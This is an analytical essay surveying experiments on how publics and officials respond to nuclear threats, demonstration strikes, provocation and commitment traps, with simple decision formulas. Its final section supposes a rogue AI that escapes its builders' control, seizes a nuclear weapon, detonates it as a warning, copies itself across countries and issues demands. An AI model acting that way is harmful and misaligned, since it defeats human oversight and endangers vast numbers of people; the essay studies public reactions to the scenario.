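A choice experiment can measure what the Munich poll left out, because it lets people choose between different compromises. Janina Dill, who also worked on the experiment in four democracies, ran one in July 2022 with two colleagues. Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon (2024), in *At any cost*, showed 1,160 Ukrainians pairs of strategies that President Zelensky might pursue over the next three months. Each strategy had five features, which the researchers varied at random:

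- how much territory Ukraine would recognize as Russian (none, Crimea, or Crimea with the Donetsk and Luhansk regions)
- how the war would probably end (full independence, neutrality without membership in the EU or NATO, or a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv)
- how many civilians would die
- how many soldiers would die
- the risk of a Russian nuclear strike (0%, 5% or 15%)

Respondents chose one strategy from each pair. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate each feature's effect by comparing how often people chose strategies with and without it. For example, if people chose strategies without territorial concessions 56% of the time and strategies that gave up all three regions 44% of the time, the effect of giving up all three regions would be −12 percentage points.

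The researchers wanted to distinguish proportional from categorical thinking. People who think proportionally weigh harms against benefits and will accept a higher risk of a nuclear strike for a good outcome than for a bad one, while people who think categorically rule out certain outcomes whatever the harm. Ukrainians mostly thought categorically, rejecting political and territorial concessions regardless of how many people would die or how likely a nuclear strike was.

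A 15% risk over three months may have been too small to change anyone's mind. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Half saw the original version. The other half saw strategies for the next year with a 5%, 10% or 45% risk of a nuclear strike and up to 160,000 soldiers' deaths.

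| | July 2022 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv | −36 points | about −31 points |
| Effect of giving up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | about −12 points |
| Reject a Russian-controlled government when they can | 79% | 76–77% |
| Choose full territorial integrity, once a Russian-controlled government is ruled out | 72% | 65% |

Raising the top risk to 45% made surprisingly little difference. Going from a 5% risk to a 45% risk reduced support for a strategy by about 4 points more than going from no risk to a 15% risk did. The higher death tolls among soldiers did not have a detectably larger effect either.

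Ukrainian respondents cared about the risk of a nuclear strike, but it affected their choices mostly when both strategies in a pair would lead to the same political and territorial outcome. In those pairs, they paid attention to the costs and tended to choose the strategy with fewer deaths and less nuclear risk. When the outcomes differed, each of the costs moved their choices by less than 6 points.

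The 76% in the third row implies that in about a quarter of choices, respondents picked a strategy that led to a Russian-controlled government over one that avoided it. That is far more than the 5% or so who chose surrender in the Munich poll. Some of these choices were probably careless, since a person clicking at random would pick that outcome half the time. Others may come from people who would accept a bad peace but would not call it "surrender". Either way, the Munich poll's wording probably explains part of its near-unanimity.

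Resistance to smaller concessions has weakened. Giving up all three regions lowered support for a strategy by 20 points in 2022 and by 12 points two and a half years later. Respondents in the second survey also gave a few points more weight to a high nuclear risk. A January 2026 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, reported by Russia Matters, found that 54% of Ukrainians, well short of nine in ten, categorically rejected handing over all of Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions) even in return for American and European security guarantees.

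Ethnic Russians in Ukraine were much less opposed to concessions, and people who trusted Zelensky were more opposed. People most affected by the war were somewhat more willing to give up territory. But Dill and colleagues could not explain the overall softening by local exposure to the war, because attitudes had not changed more in places that suffered more shelling.

### Fear among the people supplying the weapons

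Chatham House notes that Russia might also use a demonstration strike to make the West drop its support for Kyiv, by raising the prospect of further and more powerful strikes. Ukraine depends on Western weapons, so losing that support could force it to stop fighting even if its people were willing to continue.

Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner borrowed part of the Ukrainian design in *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). They recruited 10,011 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. Each person made four choices, each between two strategies for supporting Ukraine. The strategies varied in nine ways, including the territory Ukraine would lose, its political independence, deaths on both sides, the cost of aid as a share of the respondent's own economy, and the risk of a Russian nuclear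 strike on Ukraine, which was 0%, 5% or 10%.

People in all five countries wanted Ukraine to keep its territory and independence, but they also considered deaths and the risk of escalation. They cared less about the cost of aid. Western respondents weighed nuclear risk alongside other concerns, whereas Ukrainians had treated it as secondary.

Respondents were much more divided than the average suggests. About a quarter, with strongly pro-Western views, were as firm as the Ukrainians. Another quarter, with anti-Western views, were largely indifferent to Ukraine's political fate. A demonstration strike would probably not change either group's views much, so its effect on policy would depend on the half in between.

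In a second experiment, the researchers described different aid packages. Respondents thought that offensive weapons would do more to contain Russia but would also carry more risk of escalation. Pro-Western and anti-Western respondents expected opposite consequences from the same aid. After a demonstration strike, pro-Western respondents could therefore think that sending more weapons would prevent another explosion, while anti-Western respondents could think it would provoke one.

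Western fear of nuclear war has limited governments before. Peace movements grew after NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe if arms talks failed, and Rudolph and colleagues argue that these movements constrained NATO's attempts to deter the Soviet Union. But strict sanctions on Russia had broad support in the Cambridge nuclear-winter poll, so opposing nuclear retaliation is very different from wanting Ukraine to surrender.

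### When a threat provokes

Many attacks have made people more willing to fight, although threats are supposed to make them give in by increasing the harm they expect from resisting. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor turned a reluctant American public in favor of war. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats, and Americans responded with anger and support for a stronger military, although nobody had been hurt.

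Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call this effect provocation and tested whether it is real. History alone cannot settle the question, because a country may already have been willing to fight before the attack gave it a reason to. In February 2016 they described a dispute over American military flights in the East China Sea to 1,761 Americans recruited online, and randomly varied what had just happened:

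- nothing (the control group)
- China shot down an American plane, killing the pilot
- a Chinese plane flew dangerously close and collided with an American one, killing the pilot
- a Chinese plane flew dangerously close but narrowly missed
- an American pilot died when the plane crashed in a storm

The shooting raised the share of people willing to use military force to assert American claims from 40% in the control group to 64%. It also raised the share willing to accept a risk of war from 42% to 58%, and the share willing to accept some American military deaths from 27% to 38%, even though it led people to expect that a conflict would kill more Americans.

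The shooting could have increased support for force by revealing that China was more hostile than people had thought. The collision and near-miss stories control for this possibility, because the Chinese pilot behaved the same way in both and only luck decided whether anyone died. Respondents drew the same conclusions about China's intentions from both stories, yet 58% supported force after the collision and 46% after the near miss. The storm had no effect, so the death of an American pilot was not enough on its own to raise support. People reacted to a death that another country had caused while trying to coerce theirs.

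Dafoe and colleagues explain this by reputation and honor, since giving in after an attack shows others that attacks work and is humiliating. The shooting and the collision made respondents care more about punishing China and honoring the pilot, and less about the risk of war, although avoiding a deadly conflict remained their main concern overall. The researchers infer from historical cases that incidents are more provocative when they are fatal, public, explicit, intentional and insulting, and when nobody apologizes.

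A demonstration strike would have some of these features, since it would be public, intentional and probably accompanied by an explicit demand. But it would lack the most important one, because nobody would die if it went as planned. The closest comparison in the experiment is the near miss. Support for force was 46% after it and 40% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance with about 350 people in each group. An act of intimidation that kills nobody may therefore provoke much less support for force than a deadly one.

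The comparison is rough, because a nuclear explosion would be far more alarming than a close pass by a fighter jet. It could make people angrier, but it would also raise the harm they expect from resisting far beyond anything in the experiment. Being willing to use force in a dispute over airspace is also a much smaller commitment than being willing to continue a war after a nuclear explosion.

### Defiance or concession

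These findings are easier to compare with a little notation. Let *D* be how bad it would be to give the attacker what it demands, *w* the chance that resistance would prevent this, *S* the damage to honor and reputation from backing down, and *C* the expected cost of holding out, including further nuclear strikes. A person who weighs all of these will want to resist when

*w* × *D* + *S* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented values on an arbitrary scale, that *D* is 100, *w* is 0.5, *S* is 10 and *C* is 40. The left side is then 60, and the person wants to resist. If a demonstration strike raises *C* to 70, the person will want to give in, unless the strike also makes backing down so humiliating that *S* rises above 20. Whether a threat frightens or provokes people depends on whether it raises *C* or *S* more.

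The size of the demand probably matters most. Ukrainians reacted much more strongly to a Russian-controlled government than to losing three regions, and their opposition to losing territory has weakened the most. *D* is so large for a Russian-controlled government that even a 45% risk of a nuclear strike rarely changed the answer. Some people may not weigh the consequences at all, which Dill and colleagues call a categorical position, and the formula does not apply to them. *D* would be much smaller if an attacker demanded a single island or a promise of neutrality, and a demonstration strike could then make many people want to concede.

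People's responses also depend on whether the attacker has hit their own country. A deadly attack raised Americans' willingness to fight by 24 points, and Western respondents, whose countries Russia had not attacked, gave nuclear risk more weight than Ukrainians did. But personal suffering can have the opposite effect. The Ukrainians whom the war had hurt most were somewhat more open to giving up territory, perhaps because they had a better idea of *C*. A demonstration strike would threaten everyone without killing anyone, which is one reason it might frighten people more effectively than a strike on a military base.

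There is weaker evidence that people also consider whether resistance can succeed. According to polls that Dill and colleagues cite, the share of Ukrainians who believed their country would win fell from 97% at the beginning of the invasion to 88% by the end of 2024. Opposition to territorial concessions weakened over roughly the same period, but many other things also changed, so falling confidence may not be the cause. In the East China Sea experiment, Dafoe and colleagues told half the respondents that the United States had the military advantage and the other half that China did. This difference had only a sixth to a tenth of the effect of the shooting.

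That result might not hold for a weaker country. Americans who read that China had the advantage in one stretch of sea still had no reason to think their country could be conquered. People in a small country without nuclear weapons or a committed ally might see no chance of holding out after a demonstration strike. In that case *w* would be close to zero, and refusing the attacker's demands would protect only their honor.

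## Whether public opinion moves leaders

Public support for retaliating or giving in affects events only if it reaches the few people who decide, and in an American crisis that could be the president alone. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested whether politicians and officials change their minds when they learn what the public wants. Learning of public support made them notably more willing to use nuclear weapons first, but it made less difference when an enemy had already used one.

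### How opinion could reach a decision

The most familiar way public opinion influences leaders is through their fear of losing office. The political scientists Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, by describing a crisis and randomly varying what the public wanted. Members were more willing to use military force when the public favored it, and they expected heavy political damage if they went against public opinion. Voters also influence decisions earlier, by choosing who holds office. When the same researchers asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between parties or candidates, security policy affected their choices about as much as economic policy.

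Leaders may also think a decision is illegitimate if most of the country rejects it, whatever the effect on the next election. This concern could influence even people who never face voters. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public opposition made military officers wary of recommending force. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found in 2022 that members of the British Parliament changed their views on international issues after seeing polling data, which could reflect concern about legitimacy or about reelection.

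Public opinion can also influence enemy leaders. They have more reason to believe a government's threats when they see its public calling for retaliation, and more reason to press harder when they see crowds demanding peace. The Munich poll, in which 91% of Ukrainians said they would want to keep fighting after a nuclear explosion over the Black Sea, was useful to Ukraine because Russian officials who believed it would expect to gain less from such an explosion.

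On many nuclear questions, though, opinion has little effect. Several European countries host American nuclear weapons even though much of the public dislikes them and many parties oppose them. Civil servants largely control the policy, and few voters care enough to make it an election issue. After a nuclear explosion, voters would care, and officials would face more public pressure.

### Speed, secrecy and the pause between strikes

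A large nuclear attack would leave almost no time for public pressure. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and the president would have only minutes to decide whether to launch before it arrived. Most Americans would not know about the attack. Public opinion could then affect the decision only through what the president already believed about it. Van Buuren (2025), in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy for reasons like these, and that a change of strategy can reduce the problem but cannot keep the weapons under democratic control.

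An attacker that launches a single strike and then makes a demand has to give the other government time to consider it. The attacker also has to hold back further strikes, because a government gains nothing by conceding if the strikes will come anyway. During a pause of several days, pollsters could interview thousands of people, legislators could debate, and allied governments could announce what they would support. Many people would leave the cities and others would march. The attacker could set a deadline of a few hours to prevent all this, but a government might not be able to agree on a concession that quickly.

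It is hard to know whether a pause would favor retaliation or concession. Anger is probably strongest on the first day, and arguments about precedent and escalation need time to spread. But fear could also grow as the deadline approached. Opinion on nuclear questions can move within days. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that the share of military-trained Americans who wanted the president to keep sole control of the arsenal fell by 10 percentage points during a bombing campaign. The survey measured opinion on who should decide, and opinion on whether to strike may move differently.

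A pause also does not guarantee that people will know what their leaders are discussing. President Kennedy learned on October 16, 1962, that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he met with his advisers in secret for six days before he told the country. A government could also hide its negotiations with a nuclear attacker, though it could not hide the explosion for six days.

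Military planners have tended to ignore politics even when their scenarios leave time for it. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) asks why nuclear weapons are used in planners' scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945. He examines American debates during the Cold War and the political challenge of crossing the nuclear threshold, which the scenarios leave out. A government deciding whether to answer a demonstration strike would face a similar challenge, because it would have to persuade its own officials, legislators and allies while the attacker waited.

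### The experiment on parliamentarians and officials

Smetana and colleagues surveyed British parliamentarians, among them sitting members of the House of Commons, as well as British and American government employees in policy roles. The participants considered three invented crises:

- Iran has carried out a chemical attack, and the question is whether to use nuclear weapons first.
- North Korea has carried out a nuclear strike, and the question is whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
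- India and Pakistan are in a nuclear conflict, which the participants judge from outside.

The researchers randomly varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike in each crisis.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarizes the results. In the Iran crisis, participants who read that the public favored a strike were significantly more likely to endorse one, and also more likely to believe that their country would carry it out. In the North Korean crisis, public opinion influenced British officials but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians. In the South Asian crisis, all the groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public strongly supported them.

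Fear of losing office can't fully explain the effect of public opinion, because public support also influenced government employees, who cannot lose their jobs in an election. In the North Korean crisis, the only group it clearly influenced was a group of unelected officials, while parliamentarians, who do face voters, did not respond significantly. The officials may have thought a popular strike more legitimate, or they may have considered what their ministers could defend in public. Some may have taken the public's view as a hint that a strike was reasonable.

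The differences between the groups are less certain than they look. Surveys of legislators are nearly always small, and the House of Commons has only 650 members. If 100 of them took part and half read each version, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 20 points, so the survey could easily miss an effect of 10 or 15 points. A statistically significant effect in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ, because public opinion may have moved British and American officials by similar amounts.

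### Why retaliation might be different

Some notation helps to show what a weak effect could mean. Let *v* be a leader's own inclination to strike, which is negative for someone opposed. Let *s* be the percentage of the public that the leader believes supports a strike, and *k* the weight the leader gives to public opinion. The leader favors a strike when

*v* + *k* × (*s* − 50) > 0.

A hypothetical leader with *v* = −10 and *k* = 0.5 refuses to strike if *s* is 60, because the total is −5, but strikes if *s* is 75, because the total is 2.5. With *k* = 0.1, the same leader would refuse even if the whole country wanted a strike.

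The weaker effect in the North Korean crisis could mean that *k* is smaller after a nuclear attack. Sukin takes roughly this view. In Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*, she suggests that strategic and doctrinal considerations may dominate once someone has broken the nuclear taboo, and says the public is unable to act as a constraint in such cases.

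But it could also mean that *v* is further from zero. An official who is sure that the United States must answer a nuclear strike in kind, or that doing so would lead to disaster, will not be moved by a poll even if he normally takes polls seriously. Polls could still sway undecided leaders. A third possibility is that participants already assumed the public would be furious after a nuclear attack, so reading about it told them little. Sukin's description of a public that cannot constrain retaliation is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, especially since the British officials did respond.

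The Iranian and North Korean crises also differ in more than the weapon the enemy used. In these scenarios, Iran has no nuclear weapons, so a strike carries little risk of nuclear retaliation, while North Korea has them and has shown that it will use them. A cleaner test would keep the enemy the same and change only whether its attack was chemical or nuclear.

A demonstration strike would fall between the two crises. The attacker would have used a nuclear weapon, as in the North Korean crisis, but few or no people would have died. If officials discounted public opinion mainly because the enemy had broken the nuclear taboo, they would probably do so here too. If they discounted it because they felt they had to respond to a deadly attack, they would be freer to consider it after a demonstration strike.

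The experiment also varied only the public's support for nuclear strikes, so it provides no direct evidence on whether officials would be more willing to concede if they read that the public wanted to.

### Support as a source of credibility

In the Kashmir experiment, about 70% of Indian respondents chose a nuclear response whether or not Pakistan had used a nuclear weapon. Smetana and colleagues' results suggest that observers who knew this should find Indian threats more believable, which could deter Pakistan. But Sukin points out that the same mechanism increases the risks if publics become more hawkish. An Indian prime minister with public support could find it easier to make a threat and harder to withdraw it.

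The observers in the experiment were British and American, however. Pakistani generals would decide whether to believe an Indian threat, and they may already have firm views about India that a poll would not change. Public support should also be less informative where the government controls the press or people fear answering honestly, since an opponent could dismiss it as staged.

### An exchange with a campaigner

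Florian Eblenkamp criticized the article as advocacy coordinator of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty banning the weapons. The exchange began on social media, and Peace Research Center Prague's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article “Atomic Responsiveness”* contains Eblenkamp's written critique and a reply from co-author Stephen Herzog.

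In *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, Herzog (2026) defends the study against what Herzog calls selective reading. The dispute is about the study's design and interpretation, and about what the influence of public opinion means for restraint and the nuclear taboo. Herzog also argues that scholars and activists have different roles and should keep analysis separate from advocacy.

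That argument about roles is reasonable, but a study like this one can be used politically whatever its authors intend. Anyone who wants to make a nuclear strike easier could conclude that a poll showing majority support would help win over officials. A campaigner against nuclear use could instead try to reduce that support before a crisis. The article's abstract describes public opinion as both an enabling and a constraining force, and the results for first use are consistent with both readings, since participants who read of low support were less willing to strike.

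### Gaps between officials and the public

If officials and ordinary people think about nuclear weapons very differently, experiments on ordinary people are a poor guide to what leaders would do. In *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found substantial gaps between political elites and the public in support for using both kinds of weapon. Logan found that people who know more about nuclear weapons are less likely to support using them, which suggests that officials would usually be more reluctant than the public. A leader might then have to resist public pressure for a strike.

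Elites and the public can differ in their level of support and still respond similarly to new information. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the effects of 162 treatments that researchers had tested on both groups. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many gaps in attitudes come more from elites' age, gender, education and similar characteristics than from their expertise. His comparison covered political decisions in general, so nuclear decisions may be an exception. It gives some reason to expect that the factors that change public support in the nuclear experiments, such as the risk of retaliation, would also influence officials, but less reason to expect that the same percentage of officials would support nuclear use.

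Leaders also have to know what the public wants, and they often get it wrong. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) used seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 24 questions, 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites systematically thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

In the notation above, *s* is what the leader believes about the public, so a mistake about opinion can change a decision as much as a real shift in opinion. If an attacker exploded a nuclear weapon near an American ally and demanded that the United States withdraw its troops, officials who overestimate isolationism might expect voters to welcome a withdrawal that most of them would resent. New polls could correct the mistake if there were a pause, but there would be no way to correct it if the decision took only minutes.

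### The price of backing down

The idea that a vague threat can trap a president into nuclear use comes from Sagan's 2000 argument about American policy. Presidents have long been deliberately vague about whether they would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for unconscionable acts, and Secretary of State James Baker added that Americans would demand vengeance.

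This "commitment trap" depends on what political scientists call audience costs, the popularity that a leader loses by bluffing. In 1994 James Fearon proposed that these costs make a democracy's threats more believable, since everyone knows that bluffing is expensive. One can measure the cost by comparing two presidents who behave identically in the end:

audience cost = approval after no threat and no nuclear strike − approval after a threat and no nuclear strike.

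Rosendorf's commitment-trap experiment measured this with 1,001 American adults. They read invented social media posts in which a new president named Smith announced that he had learned North Korea was about to launch a chemical attack. A third saw only this announcement, a third also saw an ambiguous threat of an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response that kept all military options open, and the rest also saw an explicit threat to use the nuclear arsenal. Two days later in the story, North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The president responded with either a nuclear or a non-nuclear strike, and respondents said whether they approved of how he handled the crisis.

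Only a president who failed to carry out the explicit threat incurred an audience cost. In a follow-up with 151 people, respondents thought a nuclear response almost equally likely after either threat, so they seem to have understood the ambiguous threat but not treated it as a promise.

A threat would trap a president into a nuclear strike only if people disliked an empty threat more than the strike itself. After the ambiguous threat, approval was significantly lower when the president used nuclear weapons than when he held back. Neither the ambiguous nor the explicit threat made respondents themselves more likely to prefer nuclear use. The explicit threat could still trap a president in principle, since failing to carry it out did lower approval, but the comparison between striking and holding back covered only the ambiguous threat.

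In the experiment, even the president who backed down attacked North Korea with conventional weapons, because the researchers thought it unrealistic for a president to do nothing after 650 American deaths. The result fits polls in which many Americans approve of nuclear retaliation but would choose another response. It also means that a leader could answer a demonstration strike with conventional force and expect little punishment at home, as long as he had not explicitly promised a nuclear response. The experiment did not test how the public would treat a leader who met the attacker's demands. The public would presumably punish that leader more, both for not striking back and for making concessions.

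Leaders may also overestimate the public backlash they would face for holding back, and they would then act as if the trap were real. The researchers raise this possibility, and surveys by Kertzer and colleagues make it more plausible, since they found that foreign policy elites often misjudge the public. A president who wrongly expected outrage could order a nuclear strike that most voters did not want.

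Leaders who fear outrage can also hide what they concede. In October 1962, Kennedy ended the Cuban crisis partly by agreeing to remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey, on the condition that the Soviet Union keep the agreement secret. Public opinion did not stop him from making the concession, but it was probably one reason he kept it secret. A government facing an ultimatum after a demonstration strike might seek a similar bargain, but an attacker that wanted to show other countries that nuclear threats work would insist on a public concession.

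## When the attacker is a machine

In the experiments on retaliation and concession, the attacker was always a government. Now suppose the attacker is an AI system that no government directs or can call off, acting against the wishes of everyone who built or runs it. It gains control of a nuclear weapon, explodes it over an empty stretch of sea as a warning, announces that it has more weapons, and makes demands.

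No published experiment appears to have tested how the public would respond to a nuclear attacker that is an AI. The closest work is a set of three British studies of a threat that a government makes but a computer enforces. Other relevant evidence comes from research on how people blame machines, a few crisis exercises about an AI out of control, and polls about AI policy. How people would respond to a nuclear ultimatum from an AI has to be inferred from this work and from the experiments with human attackers.

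### A threat enforced by a computer

An automated nuclear threat is one in which a computer, once switched on, would launch without a further human decision. The Soviet Union came close to building such a system during the Cold War. Its system, called Dead Hand or Perimeter, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with Soviet leaders, it would pass the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision.

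Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether handing the launch decision to a machine makes a nuclear threat more useful. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably bring destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve. A leader who switches on an automated launch system does something similar, since the system will not hold back from a suicidal launch unless someone has programmed it to.

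The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO attack, without Putin making the decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real.

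Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether they would support Britain joining the strikes anyway. The table shows how automation changed their answers.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | higher | no clear change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
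| Support for defying the threat | lower | lower, but could be chance | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | over 13 points higher | higher | no clear change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. Support for defying it was between 42% and 47% whichever version people had read, and with about 400 people in each group, a 5-point gap could easily be chance. Automation seems to have made opponents of defiance more determined without changing many supporters' minds.

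In the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence about who would make the final decision, since a real system might let humans override it. People still found the automated threat more believable. They were also less willing to defy it, but that difference was no longer statistically significant.

The third study surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Because that is too few people to split into groups, each MP read both versions in random order. They were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, a difference of ten or eleven MPs, but they thought Putin was about equally likely to launch in either case. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the three studies are somewhat inconsistent. Unlike the MPs, the public reliably found the automated threat more believable but did not reliably back down.

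Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down if they could point voters to an unprecedented machine. The design could not test either explanation. Reading the two versions one after the other may also have encouraged MPs to give different answers.

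Automating the threat also had less effect than making it explicit. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that all participants first read a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention using nuclear weapons. In the first study, 54% supported defying this warning and 45% supported defying an explicit nuclear threat. Among MPs, making the threat explicit reduced willingness to defy it by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat reduced willingness by a further 0.18.

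The Estonia scenario differs from an attack by an AI because people can still blame Putin, threaten Russia and negotiate for him to switch the system off. The computer also follows a known rule, so, barring an accident, NATO can avoid a launch by staying out of Estonia. An AI that chose to attack could choose to attack again. The finding that probably does apply to an AI attacker is that the public thinks a threat is more likely to be carried out when no human has to give the order.

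### Two predictions

One can argue that the public would demand retaliation against an AI:

1. People would blame the AI, or someone behind it, much as they would blame a hostile state.
2. Blame would make them want to strike back.
3. There would be something to strike.
4. Giving in would not make them safer, because nobody could trust the AI to stop.

One can also argue that the public would accept concession:

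1. People would believe the AI's threat of another explosion, since it has already caused one and has no citizens or cities to lose.
2. Retaliation would neither hurt it nor stop it.
3. Giving in to a machine would be less humiliating than giving in to a rival country.
4. The AI would stop once it had what it wanted.

The British studies support the claim that people, or at least the public, would believe the threat. Believing it is not enough to make people concede, since more than 40% of the British public still supported defying Putin's computer, and most Ukrainians wanted to fight on even after a nuclear strike on one of their cities. The two arguments contradict each other about whether there would be anything to strike and whether the AI would keep its word, and neither accounts for the possibility that people might prefer to shut the AI down.

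### Whom people would blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) tested whether people find it strange to blame a machine, as philosophers have often assumed. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read a story in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the pilot deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. For some participants the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and for others it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

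Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the human who worked with it. *AI in the Sky* reports a similar result for a story in which an AI must decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child. Of those surveyed, 72% were comfortable judging the AI morally, but only 51% were comfortable judging an autonomous drone. So a sizable minority would not judge the machine and might blame a person instead.

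In most of this research the machine works for or beside a human. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, studied how much Americans blame drone operators for mistakes that kill civilians. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, studied how people divide blame when a human and a machine each contribute to harm. If an AI stole a nuclear weapon without a general's orders, people would probably still blame the company that built the AI and the government that failed to guard the weapon.

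Blaming an AI may not produce the same desire to use force as blaming a country. In the East China Sea experiment, a pilot's death made Americans more willing to use force if China had caused it, but not if a storm had. An AI falls somewhere between the two, because it acts on purpose but has no government or people to be angry with. Kneer and Christen's results suggest that many people would see an attack by an AI as more than a natural event. Feeling that their country has been insulted seems to be part of what makes people want to fight back, and nobody has measured whether an attack by an AI would make them feel that way.

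People might also refuse to believe that an AI did it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organization RAND in which a total of 50 people, many of whom had worked in government, played senior American officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was responsible. Participants wanted an assertive military response if China had done it, a broad coalition that included China if terrorists had, and rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They considered these options mutually exclusive.

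The public would have less information than those officials. If the weapon came from Russia's arsenal, many people would probably suspect Moscow of using the AI as an excuse, and a hostile government might well try that. Pressure for retaliation would depend partly on how many people believed the official explanation. This is an inference, since the exercises involved no nuclear weapon and did not survey the public.

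### What there would be to strike

Even people who blame the AI may have no way to punish it. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher whose thought experiment Kneer and Christen adapted, argues that punishment requires suffering, and machines cannot suffer. The philosopher John Danaher predicts a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. He worries that they will punish the wrong people. Kneer and Christen add that psychologists disagree about how much people punish to make wrongdoers suffer and how much to prevent future harm.

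Most supporters of a nuclear strike on Iran put some of the blame on its civilians. It would be hard to blame people for an AI's attack because they lived near a data center it was using. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, the most punitive respondents were the most willing to bomb Iran, but an AI attacker might not have a country to punish.

An AI needs computers, and someone could destroy them. If it ran in a single known building, people might see an attack on that building as both punishment and self-defense. A conventional attack would probably be enough, and most Americans prefer conventional weapons when they work as well as nuclear ones. But an AI that could seize a nuclear weapon might also have copied itself to computers in many countries, including the country under threat. In the second half of the RAND exercises, the AI agents had spread through networks around the world and were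 taking over factories. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

Support for a nuclear strike on the AI itself would therefore probably be lower than support for one on a hostile state. But people might turn their anger on the country whose company built the AI or whose army lost the weapon. Those who wanted to punish that country could support sanctions or even war, and if it had nuclear weapons, the war could be far worse than the AI's original attack.

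### Whether people would believe the AI's promise

A concession makes sense only if the attacker stops afterwards. The comparison of defiance and concession after a demonstration strike took that for granted, so it needs one more term. *D* is again the harm of granting the demand, *w* the chance that resistance prevents it, *S* the humiliation of backing down and *C* the cost of holding out. Let *t* be the chance that the attacker stops once it gets what it wants. If an attacker that breaks its word goes on to cause the same harm *C*, the expected costs are

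conceding: *D* + *S* + (1 − *t*) × *C*

resisting: (1 − *w*) × *D* + *C*.

A person will want to resist when conceding costs more, which simplifies to

*w* × *D* + *S* > *t* × *C*.

In the earlier invented example, *D* was 100, *w* was 0.5, *S* was 10, and the demonstration strike raised *C* to 70, so the left side is 60. Someone certain the attacker will stop has *t* = 1 and gives in, because 70 is more than 60. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of that compares 60 with 35 and resists. The tipping point is *t* = 60/70, or about 0.86. If giving in to a machine involved no humiliation, *S* would be zero and the tipping point would fall to about 0.71, so people would still have to trust the AI quite a lot to want to concede.

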